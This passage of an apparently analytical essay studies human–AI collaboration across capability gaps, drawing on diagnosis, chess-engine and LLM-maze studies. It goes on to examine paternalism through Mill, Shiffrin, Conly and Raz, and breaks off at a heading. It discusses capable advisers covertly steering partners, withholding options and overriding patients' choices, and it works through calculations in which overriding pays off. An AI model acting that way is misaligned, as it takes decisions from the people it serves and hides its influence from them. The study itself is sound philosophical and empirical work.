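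CORA's answers in this experiment came from Llama-4 Scout, a fairly modest model. CORA scored 93% on a larger set of dermatology questions when it used GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. If physicians treated a stronger model's advice the same way, they would lose more accuracy by overruling it.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The doctors with AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes more generally that where AI is already better than people at a decision task, people have repeatedly made its results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

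The procedure may be partly to blame. The physicians using CORA and the clinicians in all seven earlier studies committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Pairs of people who did this also gave the weaker partner too much credit. However, nobody has shown that committing first has the same effect with AI, and a doctor who sees the AI's answer first might copy its mistakes.

### What the weaker partner can add

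A weaker partner may still be right where the stronger one is wrong. CORA made 92 mistakes, and the physician's first answer was right in 48 of those cases. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have scored 94%. But neither the physicians nor a rule based on CORA's sources could reliably identify the cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong.

A formula may combine judgements of unequal quality better than a person can. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a system that combined over 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and AI models, covering more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because doctors and AI made different kinds of mistakes. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that mixed groups also beat AI-only groups,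 so the doctors contributed something that extra models did not.

This depends on the mistakes being different. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model a person and an AI who each give an answer and a confidence level. If their errors are too strongly correlated, no rule for combining the answers beats the better of the two, because most of their disagreements occur where both are close to guessing. The result doesn't cover discussions in which the two arrive at an answer neither started with.

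Outside medicine, people have also improved on a stronger system's decisions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final choice. This arrangement scored an average of 0.534 over three test problems, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of two pairings, the person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm.

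A weaker partner may also know a fact that the stronger one lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule the formula, however accurate it usually is.

People can easily mistake a groundless worry for a decisive fact that their adviser lacks. Suppose an adviser choosing between two options is right 95% of the time. In 2% of cases, the patient remembers a bad reaction to an anaesthetic that the adviser doesn't know about, and the adviser is wrong in 80% of those cases. If the patient overrules the adviser only in those cases, accuracy rises to 96.2%. If the patient also overrules the adviser because of a groundless worry in another 2% of cases, where the adviser is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls to 94.4%, which is worse than never overruling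 the adviser.

It would usually be better for the patient to mention the reaction so the adviser can reconsider and judge how much it matters. If the patient just says "no", the adviser learns only that the patient objects. The difference between Bahrami's two formulas is similar, since a weaker partner who shares both the evidence and its reliability never lowers the accuracy of a pair that uses them properly.

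Finally, the patient may know more about the goal than the adviser does. A pianist might care more about numb fingers than the adviser realises, and so be right to reject an operation that most patients should accept. Studies that mark every answer as right or wrong can't detect this contribution. The patient's knowledge of the goal can be valuable even if their medical judgement is worthless, unless the adviser already knows exactly what the patient wants.

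### When to hand over the decision

If only accuracy matters, the patient should leave the decision to the adviser when the patient's objections are wrong more often than right and the patient can't tell which ones are right. The physicians using CORA were in this position, as were the clinicians in four of Campagner's seven studies. (These were all single decisions, without the further difficulties of a treatment that two parties must carry out together.)

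A far more capable adviser can make the decision and still listen to the patient first. The best way to combine two judgements is to weight each by its reliability, and the adviser is more likely than the patient to know how reliable each one is. There is little evidence on how well this arrangement works, because people had the final say in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined.

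The two could also divide the work, with each deciding the matters they are better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the result was far from statistically significant.

All this assumes that the patient is sure of the adviser's goals. A patient who doubts them has a reason to keep a veto even if it lowers accuracy, as in the earlier choice between two treatments. This reason is separate from any value in deciding for oneself.

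## Acting jointly with a much weaker partner

Many treatments depend on what the patient does at home. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two courses. The first works 95% of the time, but only if the patient correctly makes ten adjustments to the dose. The second works 80% of the time and needs one adjustment. If the adviser could make the adjustments without error, the first course would be better. But a patient who gets each adjustment right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. For this patient, the first course works 57% of the time and the second 76%.

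An adviser that recommends a course only it could carry out makes a mistake by the standard of the shared goal, even if its medical beliefs are all true, because it has planned as if its partner were equally capable. A more capable adviser may know of more such courses, which gives it more chances to make this mistake.

### Chess with a weak partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this problem in chess. Their strong player was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero with a superhuman rating of about 3050. Their weak player was Maia, an engine that imitates human players. They mostly used a version of Maia trained on the games of people rated 1100, around the 20th percentile on lichess.org.

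A strong chess engine and a weak one played as a team on each side. In one version, a coin toss before each move decided which engine made it, and the two could not consult each other. In the other, known as hand and brain, the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine chose a move for a piece of that type.

Leela picks moves as if it will make every later move for its side. Suppose one move leaves an 80% chance of winning if Leela makes the side's next move, but only 50% if Maia does. Another move leaves 72% and 66%. Leela picks the first, but if a coin toss decides which of them moves next, the second gives a better chance of winning, 69% rather than 65%.

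The researchers built three engines that take the weak partner into account:

- The tree engine looks ahead using only Maia's own predictions of which moves are likely and who is winning.
- The expector looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and averages the chance of winning over the four combinations of who might make them. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
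- The attuned engine is Leela after extra training on games in which Leela and Maia shared each side.

Each engine then joined Maia against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. The scores count a draw as half a win, so 50% means the teams scored equally. The last column shows how the coin-toss versions did against Leela in ordinary chess, with no partners.

| Maia's partner | Coin toss | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
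|---|---|---|---|
| Tree engine | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned engine | 55% | about 56% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines beat Leela's team in both games, although Leela easily beat each of them one-on-one. The last row rules out the idea that Maia just needed a partner closer to its own level.

### How the partner-aware engines won

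Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced its side's chance of winning. In the expector's coin-toss games, its own moves lowered that chance by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Relative to Leela, the expector gave up 0.21 points per move on its own moves and gained 0.84 on its partner's.

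It did this partly by avoiding positions that its partner would misplay and partly by leading the opposing Maia into positions that Maia would misplay. A version of the expector that only set traps for the opponents scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The second figure is more relevant to the patient's case, because an adviser and a patient have no weak opponent to trap.

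The other two engines relied more on steering the game over many moves. Their partners made smaller errors than the opposing Maia even when neither of the previous two moves came from a strong engine.

In the hand-and-brain games, good advice sometimes led to worse moves. On 20% of turns against the tree engine's team, Leela's choice of piece led Maia to the move Leela had selected, which was 5.4 points better on average than the move Maia would have made alone. On another 21% of turns, Leela named a piece that Maia would not have moved, and Maia then made a different move with it from the one Leela had selected. These moves were 2 points worse on average than Maia's own first choice. With the tree engine choosing the piece, this happened on only 14% of turns, mainly because the engine agreed with Maia more often. Its choices still made Maia's moves slightly worse overall, but its team won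 because the opponents then made larger mistakes.

### Misjudging the partner

To adapt to a partner, an agent has to predict the partner's mistakes. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak players with a Maia trained on players rated 1900, the engines designed for 1100-rated partners did much worse, scoring 41.5% to 53% in the coin-toss game and 37.5% to 52.5% in hand and brain. Engines designed for the 1900-rated Maia still won when they played with the weaker Maia, scoring 51% to 57%.

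Underestimating the weak players did more harm than overestimating them. The researchers suggest that the engines designed for weaker players took risks to set traps that better players didn't fall into. Without an opponent to trap, the difference might be smaller.

Knowing a partner's general level helped the expector, but knowing the individual helped more. In tests with imitations of 23 real players, the expector had only a generic Maia of about the right rating to predict them, and its median score was 53.3%. For two other players, an exact model of the individual raised its scores from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%.

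Two partners of the same strength can make different kinds of mistakes. The expector designed for Maia scored only 44% when the weak players were a weakened version of Stockfish, a more conventional engine. An adviser who knew how often patients make mistakes, but not which ones, could choose the wrong course for them.

### Language models in a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested language models that, unlike the chess engines, could talk freely to each other. Two models each received a map of the same 6-by-6 maze with about half the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed all of it. The models had to agree on each move before making it. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for getting no closer to it.

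The researchers tested 32 models. About half solved nearly every maze when working alone with a full map. About a third did noticeably worse when given the same maze as two half-maps. Almost all did worse still when a separate copy of the model held each half. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but with a copy of itself it scored 0.39 and reached the goal in 1% of attempts. The company's much stronger GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, so the loss is not inevitable.

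Some pairs had plenty of words but didn't agree on what they meant. In one maze, a copy of xAI's Grok 3 gave coordinates with the row first, while its partner gave the column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was easy to miss.

The table shows what happened when the partners had unequal ability.

| Weaker model | Partner | Score when the partner opens | Score when the weaker model opens |
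|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | A copy of itself | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | A copy of itself | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A copy of itself | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.58 |

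In these cases, the weaker model did better with a stronger partner than with a copy of itself, and GPT-5 nano did best with the strongest partner. A wider gap therefore helped the weaker model. But the pair still did worse than GPT-5 alone, which solved these mazes perfectly when given both half-maps.

The results for Google's models are closer to the chess result. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when each worked with a copy of itself, but Flash was a better partner than Pro for Flash-Lite, at least when it opened. Davidson and colleagues observe that Pro often sent short messages, which worked well between copies but caused trouble with weaker models.

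### Letting the stronger model open

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a typical opening message, o3 set out a coordinate system, described its map, asked for the missing squares and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols meant and little else. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time, without first combining the two maps.

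The researchers then let o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took its place. Scores still rose substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't give away the solution. Bringing o3 in later to help two weaker models worked less well the longer they had already been talking.

This suggests that a strong partner should help set the terms of the work early, even if it then leaves most of the work to others. Among 53 pairings, those that shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal also tended to score higher. But stronger models do this more often, and the analysis can only partly separate the effect of sharing and agreeing from the effect of model strength.

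### What the models disagreed about

Davidson and colleagues found disagreements in about half of the conversations they examined. After they adjusted for the models' strength and family, the odds of disagreement were 0.60 times as high between two copies of the same model as between two different models. For example, if different models disagreed half the time, identical ones would disagree about 38% of the time.

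Stronger models had different kinds of disagreements. Among conversations with a disagreement, the odds of a dispute about strategy or the meaning of terms were 61% higher if the model that spoke second was strong rather than medium. If the model that spoke first was strong, the odds of a dispute about facts, such as whether a square was a wall, were 41% lower. The 61% figure is rough because the two models that classified the disputes often differed about which ones concerned strategy or meaning.

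All the models were instructed to reach the same goal, so these disputes were about how to reach it. Disagreement could also be useful. Grok 3 mini challenged its partners' wrong moves and was one of the best partners in the study, while weaker models that opened tended to disagree less. A weak partner that accepts everything may avoid conflict but miss mistakes.

### When the weaker partner can barely follow

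Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a strong guide can be worse than a weak one. In the mathematics and programming tasks, one model outlined a solution and the other carried it out. In the delivery-route tasks, one proposed a route and the other checked it. The strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The weak ones were versions of Qwen and Llama with at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

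| Task | Two strong models | Strong and weak | Two weak models |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79% | 45% | 52% |
| Short programs | 79% | 36.5% | 40% |
| Delivery routes | 83% | 65% | 69.3% |

The researchers think complex guidance overloads the weak models. In their example, a rectangle is 8 cm long and its width is 3 cm less than its length. The strong model gave correct steps for finding the area, but the weak one answered 25 instead of 40, apparently using 5 cm for both sides.

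These differences are weak evidence, because the tests used only 50 mathematics problems, 50 programming problems and 20 routing problems. The 7-point gap in mathematics is only slightly larger than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. It also came mostly from Qwen, which scored 58% with a copy of itself and 46% to 48% with a strong guide. The maze results mostly show the opposite, perhaps because the weaker models there could follow what their partners said.

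Wang and colleagues propose that the strong model adjust its help to the weak model's understanding. Their system estimates that understanding from signs in the weak model's answer, such as hedging words and logical connectives. The strong model then checks the answer, gives an outline, or breaks the problem into small steps. Average scores rose to 64% in mathematics, 43.5% in programming and 71.6% in routing. Adding a store of previously solved problems raised them to 69%, 46% and 81.3%.

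The idea is sensible, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better-matched guidance. The weak model keeps trying until the strong one judges its answer correct, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The table also gives identical scores for the strong-weak pairs and for "no guidance", supposedly a model working alone, so the study has no clear measure of what the weak models could do without help.

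Some other mixed teams do well. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models in every combination of planner and executor. It compared each mixed team with what the same money would buy from teams using only one of the two models. In software repair, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 beat this baseline by 44 percentage points. With the roles swapped, the same pair fell 8.1 points below it, and Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points below.

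Mixing models made almost no difference on questions about financial documents, where the four models were about equally accurate. On other tasks, the result depended on which model had which job, and the more important job varied with the type of task. A team can therefore benefit from unequal partners if each has a role it can perform. These models were much closer in ability than those in the study by Wang and colleagues, so this doesn't show that every gap is manageable.

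A shared instruction may also fail to produce cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers told models to maximise a group's revenue, but sharing information neither raised nor lowered the sender's own payoff. Several widely used models withheld information. They performed almost perfectly when the researchers automated the sharing, so they understood the task, and a small bonus for sharing greatly reduced the withholding. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instructions can fail to give models a common goal than that models with a common goal will fail to cooperate.

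### What carries over to people

The arithmetic of the two treatments applies to people as well as machines, and strong chess players already allow for it. Hamade and colleagues report that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, when naming pieces for a weaker partner to move, often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better. But they tested their engines only with other engines as partners, which could not learn from the stronger engine or object to its choices.

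People may also care which part of the work they do. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players rated from 400 to 2200 played hand and brain with a version of Maia rated 1500. On each turn the player could either name the piece or make the move. Many players said naming the piece gave them more control, even though the AI then chose the move. In the experiments by Hamade and colleagues, the strong engine always named the piece. A person in Maia's place might have resented this even while winning.

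The players mostly kept the same role from one turn to the next, and their moves tended to be worse after they switched. Nargund and colleagues did not assign the switches at random, so the moves may have been worse because players switched in harder positions. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about designs that keep reassigning work between a person and an AI.

The language models' troubles in the maze may not carry over. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Ten pairs of people completed an average of 2.8 out of 10 missions, although nine of the 20 people had never played before. None of the five models tested completed a mission in real time when paired with a copy of itself. Even when the clock was stopped while the models were thinking, only two of the five completed any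 missions, and they completed one each.

The comparison isn't exact, because people spoke aloud while the models typed, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. They also didn't choose the partners to be unequal. But the result suggests that people are better than these models at working out together what each partner can see. A patient can also say "I'll never manage ten adjustments", so the adviser doesn't have to guess.

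### What adapting costs

An agent that adapts to a weak partner can lose some of its own ability. Hamade and colleagues trained another version of the attuned engine only on Leela's moves, not Maia's. This version scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, compared with 12.5% for the usual version. In the coin-toss game, however, it scored only 52%, compared with 55%. An adviser that can plan differently for each partner could avoid this loss by adapting only when necessary.

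Even when an adviser and a patient share a goal, relying on the patient lowers the chance of success. The simpler treatment works 76% of the time when the patient manages it, while the demanding one would work 95% of the time if the adviser made all the adjustments. The shared goal therefore gives the adviser a reason to take over the patient's part, and that reason grows stronger as the gap between their abilities widens.

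Teaching is sometimes better than either simplifying or taking over. If practice raised the patient's accuracy from 95% to 99% per adjustment, the demanding course would work about 86% of the time and the simple one 79%. An adviser who always recommended the simple course would give the patient little practice and might never discover that the patient could improve.

Adapting to a partner can also mean steering them without telling them. The expector chose positions based on the mistakes it expected from Maia, and Maia had no way to detect this. An adviser could do the same by mentioning only the treatment it thinks the patient can manage. If the patient could already make the adjustments with 99% accuracy, the adviser's underestimate would leave them about 7 percentage points worse off, with no chance to correct it. The adviser could instead describe both treatments and say how many mistakes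 it expects, which might offend the patient but would let them disagree.

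## Paternalism: overriding a choice for the chooser's own good

An adviser who thinks a patient can't manage the more effective treatment may decide not to mention it, for the patient's sake but without the patient's consent. Philosophers call this paternalism. Shared goals can make it more likely, since an adviser who cared less about the patient's recovery would have less reason to interfere.

### What counts as paternalism

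Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will on the grounds that this will make them better off or protect them from harm. Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) requires only that the person has not consented. Suber's definition fits a very capable adviser better, because a patient who is never told about a treatment can't object to losing it.

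An adviser can interfere with a person's means or with their ends. If a patient wants to recover but refuses an operation because they overestimate its risks, an adviser who operates anyway interferes with the patient's means. If a patient would rather keep smoking than live five years longer, an adviser who hides the cigarettes interferes with an end. Agents with shared goals can disagree only about means, so an adviser who shares the smoker's goals has no reason to hide the cigarettes.

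Philosophers also distinguish soft paternalism from hard. Soft paternalists would restrict an action only if the person didn't choose it in a substantially voluntary way, for example because they were badly informed (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*). Hard paternalists would sometimes restrict informed and voluntary choices too. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepted a case of soft paternalism. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, Mill thought a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg also allowed brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, as *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) recounts.

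A large capability gap makes it difficult to draw the line between soft and hard paternalism. The person at the bridge lacks one fact, which a shouted warning would supply, but a patient who refuses an operation may lack thousands of facts that nobody could teach them in time. If soft paternalists measured the patient's knowledge against the adviser's, the patient's choices would always count as badly informed, and interference would always be allowed. They can avoid this by setting a fixed standard, such as a rough understanding of the main risks, and counting any choice that meets it as informed, even if the adviser knows far more.

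### Mill's argument from knowledge

Mill thought even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the individual. He argued that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly and in the wrong place.

This argument assumes that the chooser judges their own good more accurately than the adviser does, so a large enough capability gap removes its premise. An adviser that has studied thousands of similar patients and talked with this one for years doesn't need to rely on general assumptions about patients. It may even predict how the patient will feel a year after each treatment better than the patient can. The patient will still know some things first, such as where it hurts, but can tell the adviser. Even without such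 an adviser, Dworkin concluded in *Paternalism* that arguments from good results could support only a presumption against interference, not the near-absolute ban that Mill wanted.

Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 points to a patient and the wrong one 0. The adviser picks the right one 95% of the time and the patient 70%. If the patient chooses, they get 70 points on average, plus the value they place on choosing for themselves. If the adviser overrides them, they get 95 on average. Overriding is therefore better for the patient unless they value choosing at more than 25 points, a quarter of the difference between the right treatment and the wrong one.

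That calculation assumes that the patient loses the value of choosing whenever the adviser has the final say, even if both would have picked the same treatment. Perhaps the patient loses it only when the adviser overrules them. With two treatments and independent mistakes, the two disagree 32% of the time, and the adviser is right in 89% of those disagreements. Each override then gains about 78 points on average, so choosing has to be worth more than that to the patient for their choice to stand.

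| Adviser is right | Patient is right | They disagree | Value of choosing that rules out override, if lost at every decision | The same, if lost only when overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 40% | 5 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 14% | 5 | 36 |
| 95% | 70% | 32% | 25 | 78 |
| 99% | 60% | 40% | 39 | 97 |

If the adviser never made mistakes, every disagreement would be the patient's error, and each override would gain the full 100 points. So people who object to being overruled by a very capable adviser can't base their objection on the chance that it is wrong. They need to explain why choosing is worth so much, or why points shouldn't be added up this way.

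### Why choosing might matter anyway

One answer is that people develop judgement by using it. Mill compared the mental faculties to muscles, which improve only with exercise. Suppose making ten decisions would raise the patient's accuracy from 70% to 85%. If each of those decisions is 25 points less accurate than the adviser's would have been, the total loss is 250 points. Each later decision the patient makes alone then gains 15 points, so the gains exceed the loss after 17 such decisions. But if the adviser will always be available and decide better, the patient never needs to decide alone, and the loss is never recovered. A lasting gap therefore weakens this answer, unless good judgement is worth having for its own sake.

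Mill also held that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, whether or not it is best in itself. Showing that someone else can judge that person's good more accurately would not refute this view. Dworkin treats it as a separate strand in Mill's thought, based on the value of free choice rather than its results. Dworkin still accepts some paternalism because people can use their freedom in ways that destroy it, such as by selling themselves into slavery, which Mill himself thought should not be allowed.

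Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) argues that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. Paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they consider their own superior. Shiffrin thinks this is insulting even if it turns out well. On her account, a paternalist need not aim at the other person's good, so an adviser that took over the patient's garden because it considered itself the better gardener would also be acting paternalistically.

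Shiffrin's objection to paternalism has two parts, and only one depends on ability. A paternalist may fail to respect a person's capacity to judge, or may fail to respect that the matter is theirs to decide. If the adviser really is right 95% of the time and the patient 70%, acting on that difference doesn't underestimate the patient. Few people feel insulted when a calculator corrects their arithmetic. But a better record doesn't entitle the adviser to decide what happens to the patient's body, just as skill doesn't entitle an accountant to spend a client's money.

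### The case for interfering

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people overvalue their freedom to make mistakes. Psychologists have found that people reason badly in predictable ways, for example by being too optimistic about their own risks. These errors stop people from getting what they want, so Conly thinks a law that prevents the errors serves their own ends. She would ban cigarettes on these grounds. She sets four conditions for such laws: the conduct must really conflict with the person's long-term ends, the interference must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure may be available.

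The adviser who operates on an unwilling patient might meet all four conditions. The operation serves the patient's own goal, works, and gains 25 points on average. Explaining would be better if it could change the patient's mind in time, but it might not. Anyone who accepts Conly's argument for laws therefore needs a reason not to extend it to a capable adviser.

Conly answers the charge that paternalism is insulting by pointing out that everyone has the same weaknesses, including the lawmakers who must live under the laws they write. An adviser far more capable than the patient can't give this answer, because it would be claiming the superiority that Shiffrin objects to and would not be bound by its own rule.

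### Raz's test for authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz considers the related question of when a person has good reason to treat someone else's instructions as binding. He argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. The authority must also base its instructions on those reasons. A doctor's authority, for instance, would come from the patient's reasons to get well, not the hospital's reasons to save money.

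Raz adds that the instructions should replace the person's own assessment, whereas most people would treat them as one more thing to consider. They need to replace it because a patient who follows the adviser only when the two agree always does what they would have done anyway. With the numbers above, that patient is right 70% of the time, the same as without an adviser. To benefit, they have to follow the advice when it seems wrong to them.

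The adviser in the example seems to pass this test easily, but Raz limits what follows from passing it:

- Authority comes piece by piece. An adviser may have it over the choice of drug and not over whether the patient should move closer to their daughter.
- On some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Most people would put marriage on this list.
- People must be able to find out that the authority qualifies, a condition Raz discusses in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

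A large gap makes this last condition hard to meet. The patient who was only 69% sure of the adviser's goals had good reason to refuse its advice, so by Raz's test the adviser had no authority over them, even if its advice would have served them perfectly.

Passing the test shows that the patient ought to follow the adviser's instructions, but it does not permit the adviser to use force. People often ought to do things that nobody may force them to do, so an adviser who wants to operate on an unwilling patient needs a further argument, such as Conly's.

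### Would an agent with all our goals leave us free?

People want to make their own decisions, and an agent that shared all their goals would want this for them too. The problem of paternalism might then disappear, depending on how the shared goals include the wish to decide.

It disappears if the patient's right to decide is a constraint, a rule that no amount of expected benefit can outweigh. The adviser can argue as hard as it likes but accepts a refusal. In the example, the patient loses an average of 25 points per decision as a result.

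If deciding for oneself is one good among others, the adviser will sometimes override the patient. Suppose the patient and the adviser both value the patient's freedom to decide at 10 points, whatever the decision. Because the adviser is right 25 percentage points more often than the patient, it should take over any decision with more than 40 points at stake, which would include surgery but not lunch.

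A patient who accepted these figures would willingly hand over the decision about surgery, so there would be no choice to override. But if the patient believes their own judgement is right 90% of the time, they will think the adviser's advantage is only 5 percentage points and hand over a decision only when more than 200 points are at stake. For any stake between 40 and 200 points, the adviser wants to decide and the patient refuses. They agree about the value of recovery and the value of deciding, but disagree about how good the patient's judgement is, which people with poor judgement often get wrong.

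Valuing choice can even be a reason to interfere. Suppose the patient will make another 20 important decisions if they survive, and operating against their will raises their chance of survival by 25 percentage points. The operation takes away one decision but adds five on average. An adviser who cared only about how many decisions the patient got to make would operate.

A constraint against overriding patients' choices would forbid the adviser to override a choice even if doing so left patients with more choices overall. It would also forbid the adviser to override one patient in order to stop other doctors from overriding five. Such a rule is hard to express as a ranking of final outcomes. If the adviser and all six patients simply preferred fewer overrides, the adviser should override the one patient to prevent the other five overrides. An agent can therefore rank outcomes exactly as the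 patients do and still lack the constraint. Its designers would have to add it separately, much as some have proposed making deference an aim of its own.

An absolute constraint is probably too strong, since it would forbid stopping Mill's pedestrian from stepping onto the unsafe bridge. But the rule can allow exceptions for emergencies, or for people who don't understand the main risks, without becoming a matter of weighing expected benefits against harms. The adviser would have to show that the patient's case fell under an exception, and a better expected outcome alone wouldn't be enough.

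### What benefactors project onto others

These arguments mostly suppose that the benefactor knows what the other person wants. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) tested how well-meaning people behave when they don't know this. They gave 303 people in Cologne the power to remove options from a later participant's menu. Each option was a payment that day and another six months later. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The people with this power gained nothing from the participant's choice. They could also send advice, so they didn't need to remove an option just to express an opinion.

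People removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time on average, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% never removed an option. Those who did thought the removal made the participant better off in 65% of cases and worse off in about a quarter.

Those who intervened set restrictions that reflected their own tastes. The most patient let participants take about €1 less immediately than the least patient did, out of a maximum of €4 to €6. They also expected other people to choose much as they would. As a result, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

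Many of these people seem to have been objecting to participants' goals rather than correcting their mistakes. Economists often justify such restrictions by saying that immediate money is tempting, but delaying all the payments by a week did not reduce the interference. Ambuehl and colleagues also ran a version in which patience didn't matter, because both payments came at once. One was in euros and the other in an experimental currency, and each participant had a private exchange rate. In this version, people removed an option and called this helpful in 11.7% of rounds, down from 26.0%. People did adjust when they learned something about the participant, and were more lenient, for example, towards those who described themselves as impatient and happy about it.

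People are much less likely to interfere with a choice when the chooser knows the risks. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, asked 600 people whether to let someone else choose between €15 for certain and an 80% chance of €20. When the chooser didn't know the odds, 22% of participants imposed an option, compared with about 8% when the chooser knew them. This is close to Mill's rule that we may stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if they don't know the danger, but not if they know it and choose to cross anyway.

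But Mill also wanted people to warn others where they could. In another part of the experiment, about 80% of people supplied the odds when they had the chance. Those who also imposed an option were 29.7 percentage points less likely to supply them. Most of them probably saw no use in informing someone who wouldn't be choosing, although Grossmann estimates that about 3% of people withheld the odds strategically.

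Grossmann describes a benefactor's choice between options with the formula

$$W(z) = \phi\,U(z) + (1-\phi)\,V(z),$$

where $U(z)$ is 1 if the benefactor prefers option $z$ and 0 otherwise, $V(z)$ is the same for the chooser, and $\phi$ is the weight the benefactor puts on their own preference. The data gave a $\phi$ of about one third. This was so even when the benefactor knew what the chooser would have wanted if fully informed.

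If two agents share goals, $U$ and $V$ are identical and the value of $\phi$ makes no difference. Projection does harm when a benefactor wrongly assumes that the other person shares their goals, and people in these experiments often made this mistake. A more capable adviser could avoid it by learning what each patient wants. Greater medical ability alone wouldn't help, because an adviser can know which drug works best without knowing how much a particular patient minds being sick for a month.

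Benefactors also favoured the safe option. They imposed the certain €15 in 79.6% of cases when both they and the chooser preferred it, but imposed the gamble in only 52.2% of cases when both preferred that. Grossmann suggests people may not want to be responsible for someone else's regret. An adviser with the same habit would steer patients away from risks that both adviser and patient thought worth taking.

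### What people will give up to decide

In the worked example, overriding the choice is better unless choosing is itself worth a quarter of the stake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment that measures what choosing is worth. One person could either make a decision about a project or leave it to a partner, and stated the minimum effort they required from the partner before handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive.

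Each alternative amounted to a lottery over sums of money. The researchers later offered people the same lotteries with no decision attached, and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to them. Someone who cared only about money would have valued the two equally. On average, people valued the lottery from handing over the decision about 17% more, which means they had demanded that much extra before letting somebody else decide.

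If the patient felt the same way, they would give up a choice worth 70 points only if an adviser offered about 82. The adviser offers 95, so the patient should accept. The comparison is rough, because people may care much more about deciding on surgery than about deciding on a small laboratory project. Still, it suggests that an adviser with a large and visible advantage would often get permission if it asked, and so would have little excuse for an override.

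*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes later experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives for wanting control: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. People in both countries were willing to pay for control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, people would still mind being overruled by a gentle and respectful adviser, because they would miss relying on themselves.

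### People who hand over the decision

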